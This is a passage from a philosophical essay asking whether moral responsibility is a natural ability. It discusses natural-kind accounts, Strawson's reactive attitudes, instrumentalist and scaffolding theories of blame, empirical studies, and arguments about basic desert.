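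This fits the division of responsible agency into noticing reasons and acting on them. A 16-year-old may be as good as an adult at explaining why it would be wrong to rob a shop, but much worse at walking away from friends who are about to do it. The range of countries studied also makes it less likely that the gap is peculiar to American teenagers.

But the study compared people of different ages at one time rather than following the same people as they grew up, so some of the difference could be between generations. It also didn't test *moral* restraint. And some 17-year-olds certainly have more self-control than some 30-year-olds, but an average doesn't show which ones.

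The curves also don't show a point at which people become responsible. Icenogle and colleagues recommend different legal ages for different purposes, with a lower age for decisions that people can make calmly. Hirstein, Sifferd and Fagan argue that the law shouldn't presume full responsibility before 21. Both proposals are reasonable responses to gradual development, and both involve deciding how much restraint is enough and how many mistakes about individuals we can tolerate. The trainer faces the same problem when setting a pass mark, but here the decision can affect whether someone goes to prison.

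### Kinds without essences

The tumour patient kept his knowledge while his restraint failed, and reasoning usually matures before self-control. "Responsible agency" may therefore be only a list of separate abilities that we have drawn up, as a hotel might list a strong back, good manners and a driving licence as requirements for a porter.

A naturalist could accept that, because strength also depends on several parts of the body and is still a natural property. But the naturalist's case would be stronger if responsible agency were a *natural kind*, a grouping that exists in nature and whose members share features for a common reason. We would then have discovered at least part of the boundary between responsible agents and everything else, instead of choosing all of it.

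Gold is a natural kind with an essence, since every gold atom has 79 protons and nothing else does. It is unlikely that responsibility has anything so tidy. The philosopher Richard Boyd developed a looser account, largely with biological species in mind, on which some kinds are *homeostatic property clusters*. A cluster of this type has two parts:

1. Several properties tend to occur together.
2. Something keeps them together. Either having some of the properties makes the others more likely, or an underlying process tends to produce them all.

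No single property in the cluster is required. An orangutan that has white hair and climbs poorly is still an orangutan, because it has most of the other features and inherits them from the same ancestors as other orangutans. Diseases may work similarly. De Canson argues in *Diseases as Homeostatic Property Clusters* that a disease's symptoms, biological signs, response to treatment and likely course occur together because of a mechanism in the body. Someone can therefore have influenza without a fever, and being hot from physical work doesn't mean they have it.

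*Free actions as a natural kind* (Deery 2021) applies this account to free action. Deery starts from agents, which he already takes to be a natural kind. One mark of an agent is that it can reach the same goal by different routes. William James observed that iron filings press uselessly against a card between them and a magnet, but Romeo soon finds a way round or over a wall between him and Juliet. For Deery, free actions are roughly the most sophisticated goal-directed behaviour that humans typically engage in, and are often the sort we hold one another responsible for. He thinks people act freely when they have enough of a cluster of features that are related in the right ways to one another and to the world.

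The executive functions show how the capacities in such a cluster might support one another. Someone who can resist an impulse for ten seconds has time to notice another reason. Noticing it may lead to a better plan, and a good plan makes the next temptation easier to avoid. If so, the tumour patient and the 16-year-old don't count against the theory, because a cluster can lose a member. But for Deery's theory to hold, researchers would have to show that these capacities really do support one another, or have a common source, in a way that explains why they usually occur together. The three bodies of evidence above mostly show people having some of the capacities without the others. Clusters also lack sharp boundaries, so even if this one is a real kind, a court couldn't use it to decide a borderline case.

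### Robot cats and Martians

A natural-kind view also changes what could count as evidence against free will. In the 1960s Hilary Putnam imagined discovering that all the creatures we call cats are robots controlled by Martians. He thought we should conclude that cats are very different from what we had supposed, and that it would be perverse to conclude that there had never been any cats. The word "cat" refers to whatever those creatures really are.

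Heller (1996) suggested in *The mad scientist meets the robot cats* that "free action" may work the same way. Turner (2013) sets out the reasoning in *(Metasemantically) Securing Free Will*. People fixed the term's meaning by pointing to typical examples, such as someone deciding to hand in a wallet, and the term applies to whatever has the same underlying nature. If determinism is true, those examples were determined, so some determined actions are free, even if everybody has always believed that freedom and determinism are incompatible.

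Russell Daw and Torin Alter argue against Heller using a case from van Inwagen, in which Martians put a tiny device in every person's brain at birth and use it to control everything the person thinks and does. In that case the examples we pointed to were all actions under Martian control, and by Heller's reasoning they were free. But most of us would say that nobody in such a world had ever acted freely.

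Deery, in *Free Choices Are a Natural Kind*, calls this the central obstacle to any such view and argues that a cluster view can overcome it. The most promising way to do so is to ask what keeps the features together. In ordinary people, attention, deliberation and restraint affect one another and together produce the action. In people manipulated by the Martians, these features would appear together only because the Martians had arranged it, and the pattern might break down if the Martians stopped paying attention. This would be a different kind of cluster from the one in ordinary people. A critic could answer that Boyd's mechanisms can be outside the things they hold together, as a shared environment helps to keep a species uniform, so it isn't clear why the Martians shouldn't count as such a mechanism. Deery can reply with the argument he made with Nahmias that a manipulated action has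 its source in the manipulator.

He also has a less demanding option. As Deery notes, philosophers disagree about whether people under hidden manipulation can act freely if the manipulation works through their own capacity to reason and to endorse what they do. If they can, then some Martian-controlled actions might be free, and the objection loses its force. This position is consistent, though it would be hard to justify to the people being controlled.

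Turner has another answer, which Heller could adopt. Before modern physics, people might have said that a solid object has no empty space in it. We now know that tables are largely empty space, but we still call them solid because they hold things up and resist pressure as we expected. Suppose instead that every object is a thin shell around a vacuum, and that whenever we cut one open a demon instantly covers the hole with a new surface. Turner thinks we should then say that nothing is solid, since the truth would be too far from what we meant. Similarly, we could still call people free if we discovered that determinism is true, but not if we discovered the Martians. Our ideas about freedom developed to help us deal with other people, who sometimes manipulate one another, and we have never needed to know whether the particles in those people were deterministic to do that.

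Surveys can help show how far determinism is from our idea of freedom. Turner cites experiments in which Nahmias and colleagues described a deterministic world to people without philosophical training, and about two-thirds said that the agents in it acted freely. Other researchers have questioned how to interpret these experiments. Van Inwagen, who invented the Martian example, thinks that free will requires indeterminism, but he has said that if he learned determinism was true, he would give up that requirement and still believe in free will.

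Turner's answer works better than a simple appeal to examples, but it has a drawback for the naturalist. It makes what counts as free depend both on the underlying nature of our actions and on how much of our own picture of freedom that nature preserves, so freedom is more like solidity than like gold.

### Whether to keep the concept

One could read Galen Strawson's sceptical argument about self-created characters as claiming that responsibility has an essence that nothing could have. Susan Hurley objects, in *Is Responsibility Essentially Impossible?* (2000), that essences are supposed to explain things. Being H₂O, for example, explains why water boils and freezes when it does. A condition that nothing could meet can't explain the difference between a porter who steals a wallet and one who picks it up while sleepwalking, so it is a poor candidate for the essence of responsibility.

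This supports the view that responsibility exists more than the view that it is a natural kind. Hurley also warns against assuming that a term must pick something out merely because we introduced it with examples. The examples might have nothing important in common. People used the word "jade" for centuries before chemists found that it covered two different minerals, and "responsibility" might cover more than two different things. Deery can agree that this is possible and say that research should decide the question, though it has not done so yet.

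Some philosophers think the facts might not settle whether free will exists. Deery (2022), in *Introduction*, describes Shaun Nichols's view that "free will" can acceptably refer in two ways. Free will may not exist if the term refers only to something that fits most of our beliefs about it, but it probably does if the term refers to whatever our typical examples have in common. Nichols thinks we may use either convention, depending on our purposes. Gregg Caruso replies that this view leads to giving up free will altogether. Kelly McCormick thinks we can't leave the choice to convenience, because both sides have moral concerns. Those who would abandon free will want to protect wrongdoers from undeserved harm, and those who would keep it want to stand up for victims. McCormick gives more weight to the victims. If McCormick is right that moral concerns should settle which convention we use,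 then whether free will exists is partly a moral question, unlike whether muscles exist.

Manuel Vargas would accept that our ordinary concept of responsibility contains mistakes and would repair it. Under his *revisionism*, if most people assume that responsible agents have powers that determinism rules out, and we have no good reason to think anyone has them, we should drop the assumption and keep responsibility. But on Deery's view there may be nothing to repair, because the false assumption never fixed the meaning of "responsibility".

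Michael McKenna and Derk Pereboom have each asked Vargas what makes the revised concept a concept of responsibility. If a hotel short of strong porters redefined "strong" to mean "has a driving licence", it would still have too few people who could lift the trunks. A revised concept has to serve the same function as the old one, and Vargas's account of that function starts from the purpose of blaming people.

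That purpose also matters because our judgments about responsibility are unreliable. In a paper that Deery summarises, Henry Argetsinger and Vargas point out that people who blame others often react to features that no theory of responsibility mentions. A theory that matched all these reactions would copy their biases. But people whose reactions a theory corrects may ask why they should accept its judgments over their own. Argetsinger and Vargas think that even an accurate description of the property can't answer them, and that a theory must also explain what justifies the practice of holding people responsible.

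## How blame and accountability build the ability

Porters get stronger by lifting things, and many naturalists think people become responsible agents in a partly similar way, by being held responsible. When a father asks his daughter how she would feel if someone kicked *her*, she gets practice at noticing a reason. If this is right, blame and praise help cause responsible agency. Argetsinger and Vargas thought a theory of responsibility must justify blame and praise, and this effect might help to do that.

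### What resentment responds to

Strawson (1962), in *Freedom and Resentment*, began with how much we mind what other people's actions show about their attitudes towards us. If someone treads on your hand while trying to help you, it may hurt as much as if they had done it out of contempt, but you will feel a resentment in the second case that you don't feel in the first. Similarly, we feel gratitude towards people who meant to help us, not towards those who did so by accident. Reactive attitudes such as resentment and gratitude therefore respond to the goodwill, ill will or indifference that an action shows, and not simply to the harm or benefit.

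Strawson thought these attitudes reflect a demand that other people show us a reasonable degree of regard. We also make this demand on behalf of others, so we feel indignant when someone mistreats a stranger, and we make it of ourselves, so we feel guilt. He thought these three demands normally occur together. Someone who resented every slight but felt nothing when other people suffered the same treatment would be a kind of "moral solipsist".

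Resentment can go away for two kinds of reasons. Suppose a porter drops a trunk on your foot. If you learn that somebody pushed the porter, you no longer think the accident shows a lack of regard, but you still expect regard from the porter. Philosophers call this an *excuse*. If you learn instead that the porter has severe delusions and thought the trunk was attacking them, you may stop expecting regard from them, at least for now. This is an *exemption*. Strawson thought that we then tend to take the *objective attitude*, in which we see a person as someone to manage, treat or train. We may pity or fear such a person, but we can't quarrel with them, and we can only pretend to reason with them.

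We can also take the objective attitude towards ordinary adults, perhaps out of curiosity or to escape the strain of a relationship. Strawson doubted that anyone can keep this up for long.

### Why determinism would not end it

Strawson asked whether accepting determinism would, or should, put an end to the reactive attitudes, and he answered no to both. Determinism doesn't give everyone an excuse. If people only ever injured one another by accident or for good reasons, that would show universal goodwill, which no theory about causes implies. In his view, determinism doesn't exempt everyone either, because abnormality can't be universal.

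That leaves the possibility that believing in determinism might lead us to take the objective attitude towards everybody. Strawson admitted that this isn't self-contradictory, but he found it practically inconceivable because we are so committed to personal relationships. He also pointed out that when we take the objective attitude towards someone with severe delusions, we do so because the delusions get in the way of ordinary dealings with them, not because we have concluded that their behaviour is determined in a sense that might apply to everyone's.

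Strawson thought that asking whether we *should* give up attitudes such as resentment misunderstands them. We never chose to have them, any more than we chose to learn from experience. We can criticise particular cases of resentment or change our standards for it, but he thought the framework of attitudes as a whole neither needs nor allows a justification from outside. If we could somehow choose, it would be rational to decide by what human life would gain or lose, and whether determinism is true would have no bearing on the choice.

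The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Paul Russell's objection to Strawson's argument about exemptions, which is that determinism could show that normal human beings are incapacitated, even if it couldn't show that they are abnormal. If everyone went blind, blindness would be normal, but nobody could see. Strawson therefore needs a reason to think that determined people still have the capacities that matter. The naturalist can supply one, since the general ability to act on moral reasons seems as compatible with determinism as physical strength is, but this uses the ability to explain part of what Strawson explained by the attitudes.

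Other philosophers, including his son Galen, have doubted that we are so deeply committed to the attitudes. Pamela Hieronymi's book *Freedom, Resentment, and the Metaphysics of Morals* describes two common readings of the central argument. On one, we are psychologically unable to give up the attitudes across the board, much as we are unable to remember everything we hear. On the other, nobody can support or challenge a whole practice with concepts that the practice itself supplies. The second seems the stronger argument, because people are unable to stop doing all sorts of things that they would be better off without. (Readers also disagree about whether Strawson thought that the attitudes make people responsible or that they detect a responsibility already there.)

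Strawson's remarks about children are the most useful part of his essay for understanding how the ability develops. Parents can't take either attitude in its pure form toward a small child, because the child is still becoming capable of full moral relationships. They rehearse those relationships with the child, and the rehearsals gradually become real moral relationships. Strawson thought it would be grotesque to describe this as the child escaping determinism bit by bit.

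### Responsibility as being open to influence

Strawson was correcting those he called "optimists", who defended blame and punishment as ways to regulate behaviour. Moritz Schlick had developed this idea in 1930. Bonicalzi (2024), in *Free Will A Pseudo Problem*, explains that Schlick regarded free will as a false problem, produced by confusion over words such as "freedom", "determinism" and "law". A law against theft compels people, on the assumption that some of them want to steal, whereas a law of psychology only describes what people do and so can't force anyone to act against their wishes.

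Schlick then needed to show that responsibility requires only the absence of compulsion. *Is Free Will A Pseudo-Problem?* (Campbell, 1951) sets out his argument before attacking it. Schlick thought punishment was meant to educate, by giving the offender a motive not to repeat the act and discouraging other people from copying it. For Schlick, the person responsible is the one we should punish or reward for this to work. A thief's great-grandmother may have helped to cause the theft by passing on a bad temper, but she is out of reach, and nobody can say how much she contributed. Punishment can do some good by acting on the thief's own motives. Someone who acted with a pistol at their chest is not responsible, because punishing them would not usefully change their motives.

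The philosopher J. J. C. Smart gave a similar account in 1961, with an example about two schoolboys who haven't done their homework. One is lazy, and threats or promises would get him to work. The other, Tommy, is so stupid that neither would make a difference. It makes sense to hold the lazy boy responsible and not Tommy, even if both boys' behaviour is fully determined.

This theory makes responsibility thoroughly natural, because psychologists can find out who responds to threats. But as an account of what we mean by responsibility, it counts some creatures as responsible that it shouldn't. Campbell's example is a dog that steals the chops meant for its master's lunch. Punishing the dog may well improve its future conduct, so Schlick's theory seems to make it morally responsible. The same goes for a one-year-old who hits people and can learn not to.

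Schlick's account also leaves out people it should include. Historians often hold the dead responsible for what they did, although nobody can now affect their motives. A defender could say that a person need only be open to influence *in principle*, but Campbell thought Schlick couldn't accept this, because Schlick's whole account rests on our power to control future conduct. We also often make allowances for offenders who had terrible childhoods, without supposing that they respond any less to punishment.

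A simpler explanation than Campbell's for why we excuse the dog is that it has no idea why taking the chops was wrong. It can learn that taking them leads to a smack, but that isn't a moral reason to leave them alone. Campbell thought we excuse the dog because we assume it couldn't help what it did, whereas we believe humans have a freedom that breaks the chain of causes. That doesn't follow from the fact that we excuse the dog.

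The other complaint is that the theory turns blame into manipulation. R. Jay Wallace objected that we blame a particular person for a past wrong, whereas a policy of producing good effects would have us consider everyone our response might influence. In exceptional cases, such a policy could even give us reason to treat an innocent person as guilty. Strawson made the related point that the optimists had left out the feelings that blame expresses. Blame may regulate behaviour, and he agreed that we should change a practice if it turns out not to work as we had thought. But people who blame a thief are usually expressing what they feel about the theft, which is partly why the blame affects the thief.

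### Two ways of repairing the theory

McGeer (2014) reads Strawson himself as a consequentialist of sorts, as well as a naturalist and a pragmatist. This reading is controversial, but it shows how one might combine his theory with consequentialism. The newer accounts differ from Schlick's and Smart's in two ways. On the newer accounts, the aim of holding people responsible is to make them more sensitive to moral reasons, not merely to make them behave. These accounts also justify the practice as a whole, so a particular act of blame can be appropriate even if it does no good.

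Victoria McGeer and Philip Pettit are mainly interested in how the first of these happens. Suppose that a young porter has read a guest's letters, and the guest says, "Those were private. What were you thinking?" Their account would explain what this does in roughly four steps:

1. The guest addresses the porter as someone who could have respected the guest's privacy, and who now owes an explanation.
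2. The porter cares what other people think, and so becomes aware of a reason that they had missed or ignored.
3. The next time there is a letter on the desk, the porter imagines having to explain themselves to its owner.
4. The imagined guest makes the porter more likely to notice the reason and act on it, so the porter is now closer to being the sort of person the guest took them for.

McGeer and Pettit call this *scaffolding*. The audience may be more sensitive to moral reasons than the porter is, and the porter can gain some of that sensitivity by anticipating how it will react. On this view, responsible agency consists partly in responding to reasons directly and partly in responding to what other people expect.

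The guest in step 1 assumes that the porter already has some of the ability that the porter gets in step 4. This isn't circular, because the ability comes in degrees and the porter needs only enough of it to understand the complaint and mind about it. If the porter had none, the complaint would be a mistake, like complaining to the desk. It is much more worrying that an audience can be wrong. Scaffolding makes people responsive to moral reasons only if enough of the audience already is. Robert, the racist in Coates and Swenson's example, lived among white neighbours whose expectations would have made him *less* sensitive to the claims of the people they enslaved.

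In *Building Better Beings* (2013), Vargas separates the question of what justifies our responsibility practices from the question of what makes somebody a responsible agent. He argues that a system of these practices can be justified by the way it supports our agency, which he calls the *agency cultivation model*. He explains what makes somebody a responsible agent by the capacities they need, and gives a further account of the norms for when praise and blame are in order. He thinks these capacities depend on a person's circumstances as well as on the person, so someone may be able to respond to moral reasons in one setting and not in another. Similarly, Whittle's singer can sing perfectly well except in front of her aunt.

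Vargas justifies the system of blame as a whole, so he can account for blame that achieves nothing. Suppose the young porter despises the guest and ignores the complaint. The guest's indignation can still have a proper place in the system, because the system would be less stable and effective if people were indignant only when they expected results. Similarly, a referee doesn't have to work out whether a particular penalty will improve the player's conduct before giving it.

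McGeer sees a danger in separating the questions: if the practice is justified by its general effects, those effects might justify blaming a person who doesn't count as a responsible agent on Vargas's other account. Jefferson (2019), in *Instrumentalism about Moral Responsibility Revisited*, tries to avoid this problem by returning to a view closer to Smart's. For Jefferson, responsible agents are those who can develop and maintain moral agency by being held responsible. Dogs don't qualify, since we can change what a dog does but can't get it to understand what was wrong with doing it.

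On Jefferson's account, children are partly responsible. If little Jane kicks little Jimmy, Jefferson would tell her off, ask how she would like it, and perhaps take away half an hour of computer games, but would blame her less than an adult who kicked him. If a one-year-old hits someone, Jefferson would just move the child's hand away and say no. Treating responsibility as a matter of degree means Jefferson doesn't have to say that parents hold children responsible who aren't. It also means that Jefferson can't measure responsibility by how easily blame changes a person, because children would then be more responsible than adults. Responsibility depends instead on the capacity to be moved by moral reasons, so here Jefferson's theory relies on something very like the reasons-responsiveness that Vargas describes separately.

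Jefferson also replies to the charge of manipulation. People who blame a thief needn't be thinking about the thief's moral education, and blame may work better if they aren't. This is plausible, since people probably learn less from someone's anger if they notice it is a teaching technique. But Jefferson accepts that if some of our ways of blaming don't make people more sensitive to moral reasons, we should give up those ways of blaming where we can.

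### How this differs from training a muscle

Training builds strength too, and a good trainer may expect more of a lifter than the lifter has managed so far. But once the lifter can lift 100 kg, the trainer's expectations are not part of that ability. The lifter's muscles, nerves and technique raise the bar, and they would do so even if the lifter had never cared what anyone thought.

If McGeer and Pettit are right, responsible agency differs from physical ability because sensitivity to other people's expectations not only helps to build it but remains part of it. If the porter spent a year alone on an island, the porter's muscles may shrink from lack of use, though not from solitude itself, while the porter's moral sensitivity might fade because there was nobody to answer to.

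This doesn't make responsible agency any less natural. The porter can still imagine an audience on the island, and whether someone has this habit of mind is a psychological fact about them. The difference matters more for how much credit we can give an individual. Moving to another hotel doesn't change a porter's strength, but a porter who is honest among honest colleagues may become less honest among thieves, and it is hard to say how much of the earlier honesty was the porter's own.

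### Evidence that the loop works

These theories claim that other people's disapproval makes people more responsive to moral reasons. Economists have tested part of this claim with *public-goods games*. In a typical game, four players each have 20 tokens, which they can keep or put in a common pool, and every token in the pool pays 0.4 tokens to each of the four. If everyone contributes everything, each gets 80 × 0.4 = 32 tokens. A player who keeps all 20 while the others contribute everything gets 20 + (60 × 0.4) = 44. So the group does best if everyone contributes everything, but each individual does best by contributing nothing. Contributions usually fall as the game goes on.

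David Masclet and three colleagues (2003), in *Monetary and Nonmonetary Punishment in the Voluntary Contributions Mechanism*, let players respond to what others in their group had contributed. Groups of four first played ten rounds without being able to respond. In the next ten, players in some groups could pay to reduce one another's earnings, while players in others could only send points to show disapproval, at no cost to anyone. Contributions rose under both systems, at first by similar amounts, but the fines worked better in later rounds.

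Strikingly, the points had an effect even though they had no value. Schlick's theory emphasizes reward and punishment and doesn't obviously predict this. But the experiment measured what players contributed, not why. Some may have come to see that keeping their tokens was unfair to the others, and some may just have disliked getting the points. McGeer and Pettit could say that disliking the points is often how people begin to see the unfairness, though the experiment was too short to show this.

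*Restorative justice conferences* are a better test, because researchers can track what people do long after the disapproval. An offender meets the victim, usually with a trained facilitator and family or friends of both, to hear what harm the crime did and agree on how to make up for it. Heather Strang and colleagues (2013) reviewed ten randomised trials with 1,879 offenders. Over the next two years, offenders assigned to a conference committed fewer new crimes on average than those who were not, but the difference was small, at about 0.15 standard deviations. If half of the comparison group had reoffended, an effect of that size would mean roughly 44% of the conference group did.

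Random assignment makes it unlikely that the conferences just attracted offenders who were going to reform anyway. But everyone in the trials had agreed to a meeting before the researchers assigned them, so we can't tell from the results what would happen if courts forced unwilling offenders to attend. We also can't tell whether *blame* was what helped, because a conference includes an apology, a plan and the company of people who want the offender to do better. Jefferson cites work by Hanna Pickard on how irrational and unhelpful blame can be. The trials support the view that calling people to account can change them, and perhaps also that anger alone is a poor way to do it.

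### Someone whom blame will never change

On Jefferson's account, a person isn't a responsible agent if being held responsible could never make them more sensitive to moral reasons. If some people with psychopathy are like this, which is disputed, they are exempt from moral blame however cruel they are. We could still call their actions wrong and their characters callous, and threaten them with punishment, but we would have to stop expecting them to see the point. Vargas resists this conclusion because he thinks the norms of a justified practice determine who is responsible, not a particular person's openness to influence.

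The comparison with strength supports Vargas here, because a porter whom training can't make any stronger is still strong, and a person whom blame can't improve might likewise still be responsible. Jefferson considers someone of great moral wisdom who has stopped developing but occasionally does wrong, and replies that anyone who does wrong when they could have avoided it still has something to learn. The definition also includes the words "develop *and maintain*", and even the strongest porter has to keep training to stay strong.

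That answer doesn't cover someone who dies soon after doing wrong. Suppose that a porter of ordinary moral sensitivity steals a guest's wallet and dies an hour later. Jefferson says that the dead were responsible and blameworthy while they lived but that, strictly speaking, they no longer are. It would be strange to say that the porter stopped being to blame for the theft when he died.

Most of the people we call hopeless are probably neither morally blind nor dead. Marek, the porter who seldom acted on the reasons he noticed, may understand all the guests' complaints about him and never change. Jefferson would exempt him if he can't change but not if he merely won't, and years of useless complaints wouldn't show which is true.

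Smart's example shows another difficulty with Jefferson's account. Punishing Tommy for his homework won't help him, but it might influence the rest of the class. If the effects on everyone help justify the practice, they might justify blaming a boy who isn't responsible, to teach others a lesson. Jefferson replies that in practice this doesn't improve other people's moral agency. That may well be true, since children who see a teacher punish someone for what he can't help may learn mainly that the teacher is unfair. But most people would say that punishing Tommy is wrong even if the class did learn from it, because he doesn't deserve it.

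## Whether having the ability makes blame deserved

Responsible agency may be necessary for deserving blame without being enough. Tommy doesn't deserve punishment for not doing his homework, because he couldn't have done it. That doesn't imply that his lazy classmate, who could have done it, does deserve punishment. Similarly, a hotel shouldn't hire a porter who can't lift the trunks, but being able to lift them doesn't entitle anyone to the job.

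Suppose naturalists are right about the ability. The porter who kept the guest's wallet could have recognised the guest's need and acted on it, and psychologists can confirm this. The porter also knew that keeping the wallet was wrong. What else, if anything, must be true for the porter to deserve blame?

The weightlifter who lifts the most deserves the medal only because of the competition's rules, and the organisers could have given the medal for the best form instead. In debates about responsibility, philosophers usually mean *basic desert* by "deserve", which is deserving blame or praise just for what one did, apart from any good that blaming or praising does. If the porter deserves blame in this sense, the porter deserves it even if blame would help nobody.

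### What strength doesn't settle

If a hotel fines a porter £20 for dropping a trunk, somebody has to justify the fine, whereas nobody has to justify the back pain the porter gets from lifting the trunk badly. Hieronymi (2020) makes the same distinction in *Fairness, Sanction, and Condemnation*, where a hangover is a consequence of drinking too much but not a sanction for it. A sanction is a burden that a person or institution creates and attaches to a failure. Because people choose to impose sanctions, we can ask whether a sanction is fair.

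Facts about strength therefore don't tell us how anyone may treat the porter until we add a norm:

1. The porter can lift 100 kg.
2. The hotel may give the heavy trunks to anyone who can lift 100 kg.
3. So the hotel may give the heavy trunks to the porter.

A physiologist can establish the claim about what the porter can lift, but not the rule about who may get the trunks. The argument about blame has the same form:

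1. The porter did wrong, and could have recognised and acted on the reason not to.
2. People who do wrong when they could have done this deserve blame.
3. So the porter deserves blame.

Most people find the norm that someone deserves blame for doing wrong when they were able to do better so obvious that they don't notice they are using it. A naturalist can either defend it as a norm or claim that we don't need it because deserving blame is *the same property* as having done wrong with the ability to do better.

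### Moore's open question

In *Principia Ethica* (1903), G. E. Moore argued against claims of this kind about goodness. He held that "good" can't mean "pleasant", for example, because we can know that something is pleasant and still sensibly ask whether it is good. If the two words meant the same thing, this would be like asking whether a bachelor is unmarried. Moore thought the question would stay open whatever natural property replaced pleasantness, and concluded that goodness isn't a natural property.

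We can ask a similar question about the porter: "This agent was reasons-responsive and did wrong, but is blame deserved?" Someone can understand the words and still ask this. Pereboom understands them and answers no. So "deserves blame" doesn't *mean* "did wrong while reasons-responsive".

One answer to Moore is that we can only ask whether something is right by using the standard we already have. Pigliucci (2013), in *LessWrong on morality and logic*, discusses Yudkowsky's version, in which "right" refers to a logical function for ranking outcomes. When we ask whether the function's rankings are really right, we use that same function, which ranks life and consciousness above paperclips. Pigliucci objects that Yudkowsky has merely assumed that life and consciousness are better. Logic needs axioms, and in Pigliucci's view the axioms of morality come from the biology of social animals like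 us.

Neither view settles whether the porter deserves blame, because human starting points seem to conflict. We tend to resent thieves but also to think it unfair to blame people for what they couldn't help. A function that captured both tendencies might not give a clear answer.

### Two concepts, one property

Many naturalists reply that Moore confused words with properties. Someone who knows no chemistry can know that a glass contains water and still sensibly ask whether it contains H₂O. The question is open to them because the concepts differ, even though water is H₂O. Deserving blame might similarly be a natural property that we think of in two ways.

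This is a good reply to Moore's argument as a proof, but it shows only that the identity is possible. Someone could use it just as well to defend the claim that deserving blame is the same property as being left-handed. Naturalists also need a positive reason to accept the identity they propose.

Chemists had such a reason for water. People already knew water as the stuff that fills lakes, freezes in winter and dissolves salt, and H₂O explained all of this. Deserving blame is supposed to make blame fair or fitting. To show that the porter's unused ability does this, we would have to show that it makes blaming the porter fair. But that is the norm we were trying to do without, whereas the chemists needed no premise about how we ought to treat anyone.

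A naturalist could instead look for something that desert explains, such as the anger people often feel at undeserved punishments. But people get just as angry when they wrongly believe that a punishment was undeserved, so the belief seems to be enough to explain the anger. By contrast, the ability helps to explain why an honest porter returns a wallet.

The reply about water and H₂O therefore doesn't show that wrongdoers with the ability deserve blame. It might still be useful if we had a good argument that they do. A naturalist could then say that a natural property makes them deserve it, and Moore's question wouldn't refute this.

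Hieronymi raises a related difficulty for people who justify blame by saying it is deserved and explain no further. If "the porter deserves a fine" means only that a fine would be fair, it can't also explain why the fine would be fair. If desert is a further fact that makes the fine fair, we can ask why it does. Some philosophers would answer that there is no further explanation, and that we might as well ask why pain is bad. Hieronymi finds this unsatisfying, because asking why someone deserves something seems reasonable in a way that asking why pain is bad does not.

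### A being with no natural properties

The philosopher Alexander Pruss discusses another argument against identifying moral properties with natural ones. Let M be a moral property, such as being guilty of something. The argument is then:

1. For any natural property N, there could be a being that has M but lacks N.
2. If M and N were the same property, nothing could have one and lack the other.
3. So M isn't identical with any natural property.

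We support the first premise by imagining an agent with no matter, energy or position in space, such as an angel, that breaks a promise and is guilty of doing so. But imagining such an agent doesn't prove that it is possible, since people can also imagine water that isn't H₂O, which is impossible.

*Functionalists* have a more direct reply. They define a property by what a thing does, not by what it is made of, just as we call something a clock because it keeps time, whether it is brass or plastic. Responsible agency seems to be a property of this sort. An angel has it if, and only if, it can recognise moral reasons and act on them, so the angel isn't an example of something that has responsible agency but lacks the ability. The ability is still natural, even if psychologists never study it in angels.

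Pruss considers a slightly different reply, on which the same property could be natural in us and non-natural in an angel, as being a cause might be. But then moral properties could be identical only with very general properties that an angel could share, which rules out having a brain. That would be a serious problem for anyone who thought that responsible agency *is* a network of brain regions, but a much smaller one for a theory of reasons-responsiveness, which doesn't mention brains. Still, the reply defends only the claim that the ability is natural. If the angel could have kept its promise and didn't, we can still ask whether it deserves blame, just as we can with the porter.

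### Galen Strawson's regress

Galen Strawson thinks that nobody ever deserves blame in the basic sense. His argument, which Strawson (1994), in *The Impossibility of Moral Responsibility*, calls the Basic Argument, runs roughly as follows when applied to the porter:

1. The porter kept the wallet because of how the porter was, mentally speaking. Perhaps the porter was greedy and cared little about strangers.
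2. So to be truly responsible for keeping the wallet, the porter must be truly responsible for being like that, at least in some respects.
3. To be truly responsible for being like that, the porter must have consciously chosen to be like that, and succeeded.
4. But nobody can make a reasoned choice without already having some values or preferences to choose by.
5. To be truly responsible for the choice, the porter must also be truly responsible for those earlier values.
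6. The porter must therefore have chosen those values too, in the light of still earlier ones, and so on without end.
7. Nobody can complete an infinite series of choices, so nobody is truly responsible for anything.

The argument doesn't assume determinism. If chance gave the porter some of these values, the porter isn't responsible for chance either. Galen Strawson also accepts that people can change themselves. But how they try to change and how well they succeed depend on what they were already like.

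Galen Strawson explains "true" responsibility with the story of heaven and hell. If we had it, it would at least make sense to suppose that eternal torment could be a just punishment for some of us. Hartman notes in *Constitutive Moral Luck and Strawson's Argument for the Impossibility of Moral Responsibility* that several philosophers find this example confusing, and he prefers a less dramatic definition from Strawson's later work. On that definition, which is very close to basic desert, true responsibility is what would make punishment fair without any practical justification.

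In *The Bounds of Freedom*, Galen Strawson agrees that normal adults are, in an important everyday sense, fully responsible for what they do. He can therefore accept that the porter has every ability naturalists describe. He denies only that having these abilities could make punishment *ultimately* just. He thinks punishing people for their actions is ultimately no more just than punishing them for their natural hair colour.

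Step 2 would be absurd if it were about strength, since people can be strong without being responsible for their muscles. So the regress is an objection to the norm that having the ability to act on moral reasons makes blame deserved, not to the claim that people have that ability.

Step 2 is also the step most critics object to. Robert Kane tries to stop the regress with choices we make when torn between duty and self-interest. Kane argues that if such a choice is undetermined, it has no sufficient earlier cause that we would also have to be responsible for. Galen Strawson asks why someone whose undetermined effort turns out well isn't merely lucky.

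Hartman argues instead that common sense doesn't clearly support step 2. Suppose two judges would each take a bribe, but only one is offered one. Most of us blame the judge who takes it more than the one who never had the chance, although the difference between them is luck. This suggests that luck can affect how much blame people deserve. But we also tend to say that people deserve blame only for what they control, which supports step 2. Galen Strawson's main reason for step 2 is that it is implicit in ordinary thought, so he needs to explain why this part of ordinary thought should outweigh the part that conflicts with it, and Hartman doesn't think he has.

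Hartman's objection weakens the argument but doesn't show that anyone has basic desert. If our intuitions about luck conflict, defenders of desert can't simply rely on the ones that support their view either.

### Free choices without desert

Bruce Waller (2011), in *The Basic Argument against Moral Responsibility*, reaches a similar conclusion by comparing people. Karen and Louise both know that their supervisor is about to make a racist hiring decision. Both find racism repulsive and know that objecting would probably stop the decision but would harm their careers. Karen objects and Louise doesn't.

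Waller thinks only four things could explain the difference between Karen and Louise. If it was chance, neither woman deserves anything for it. If each woman has a miraculous power to choose independently of all causes, we have given up on naturalism. If their situations differed in some way, neither woman chose her situation. That leaves a difference in character, perhaps because Karen is more reflective or more confident that her efforts will succeed. Karen may have worked on these qualities herself, but earlier advantages that she didn't choose made that possible. Waller concludes that it is unfair to praise Karen and blame Louise.

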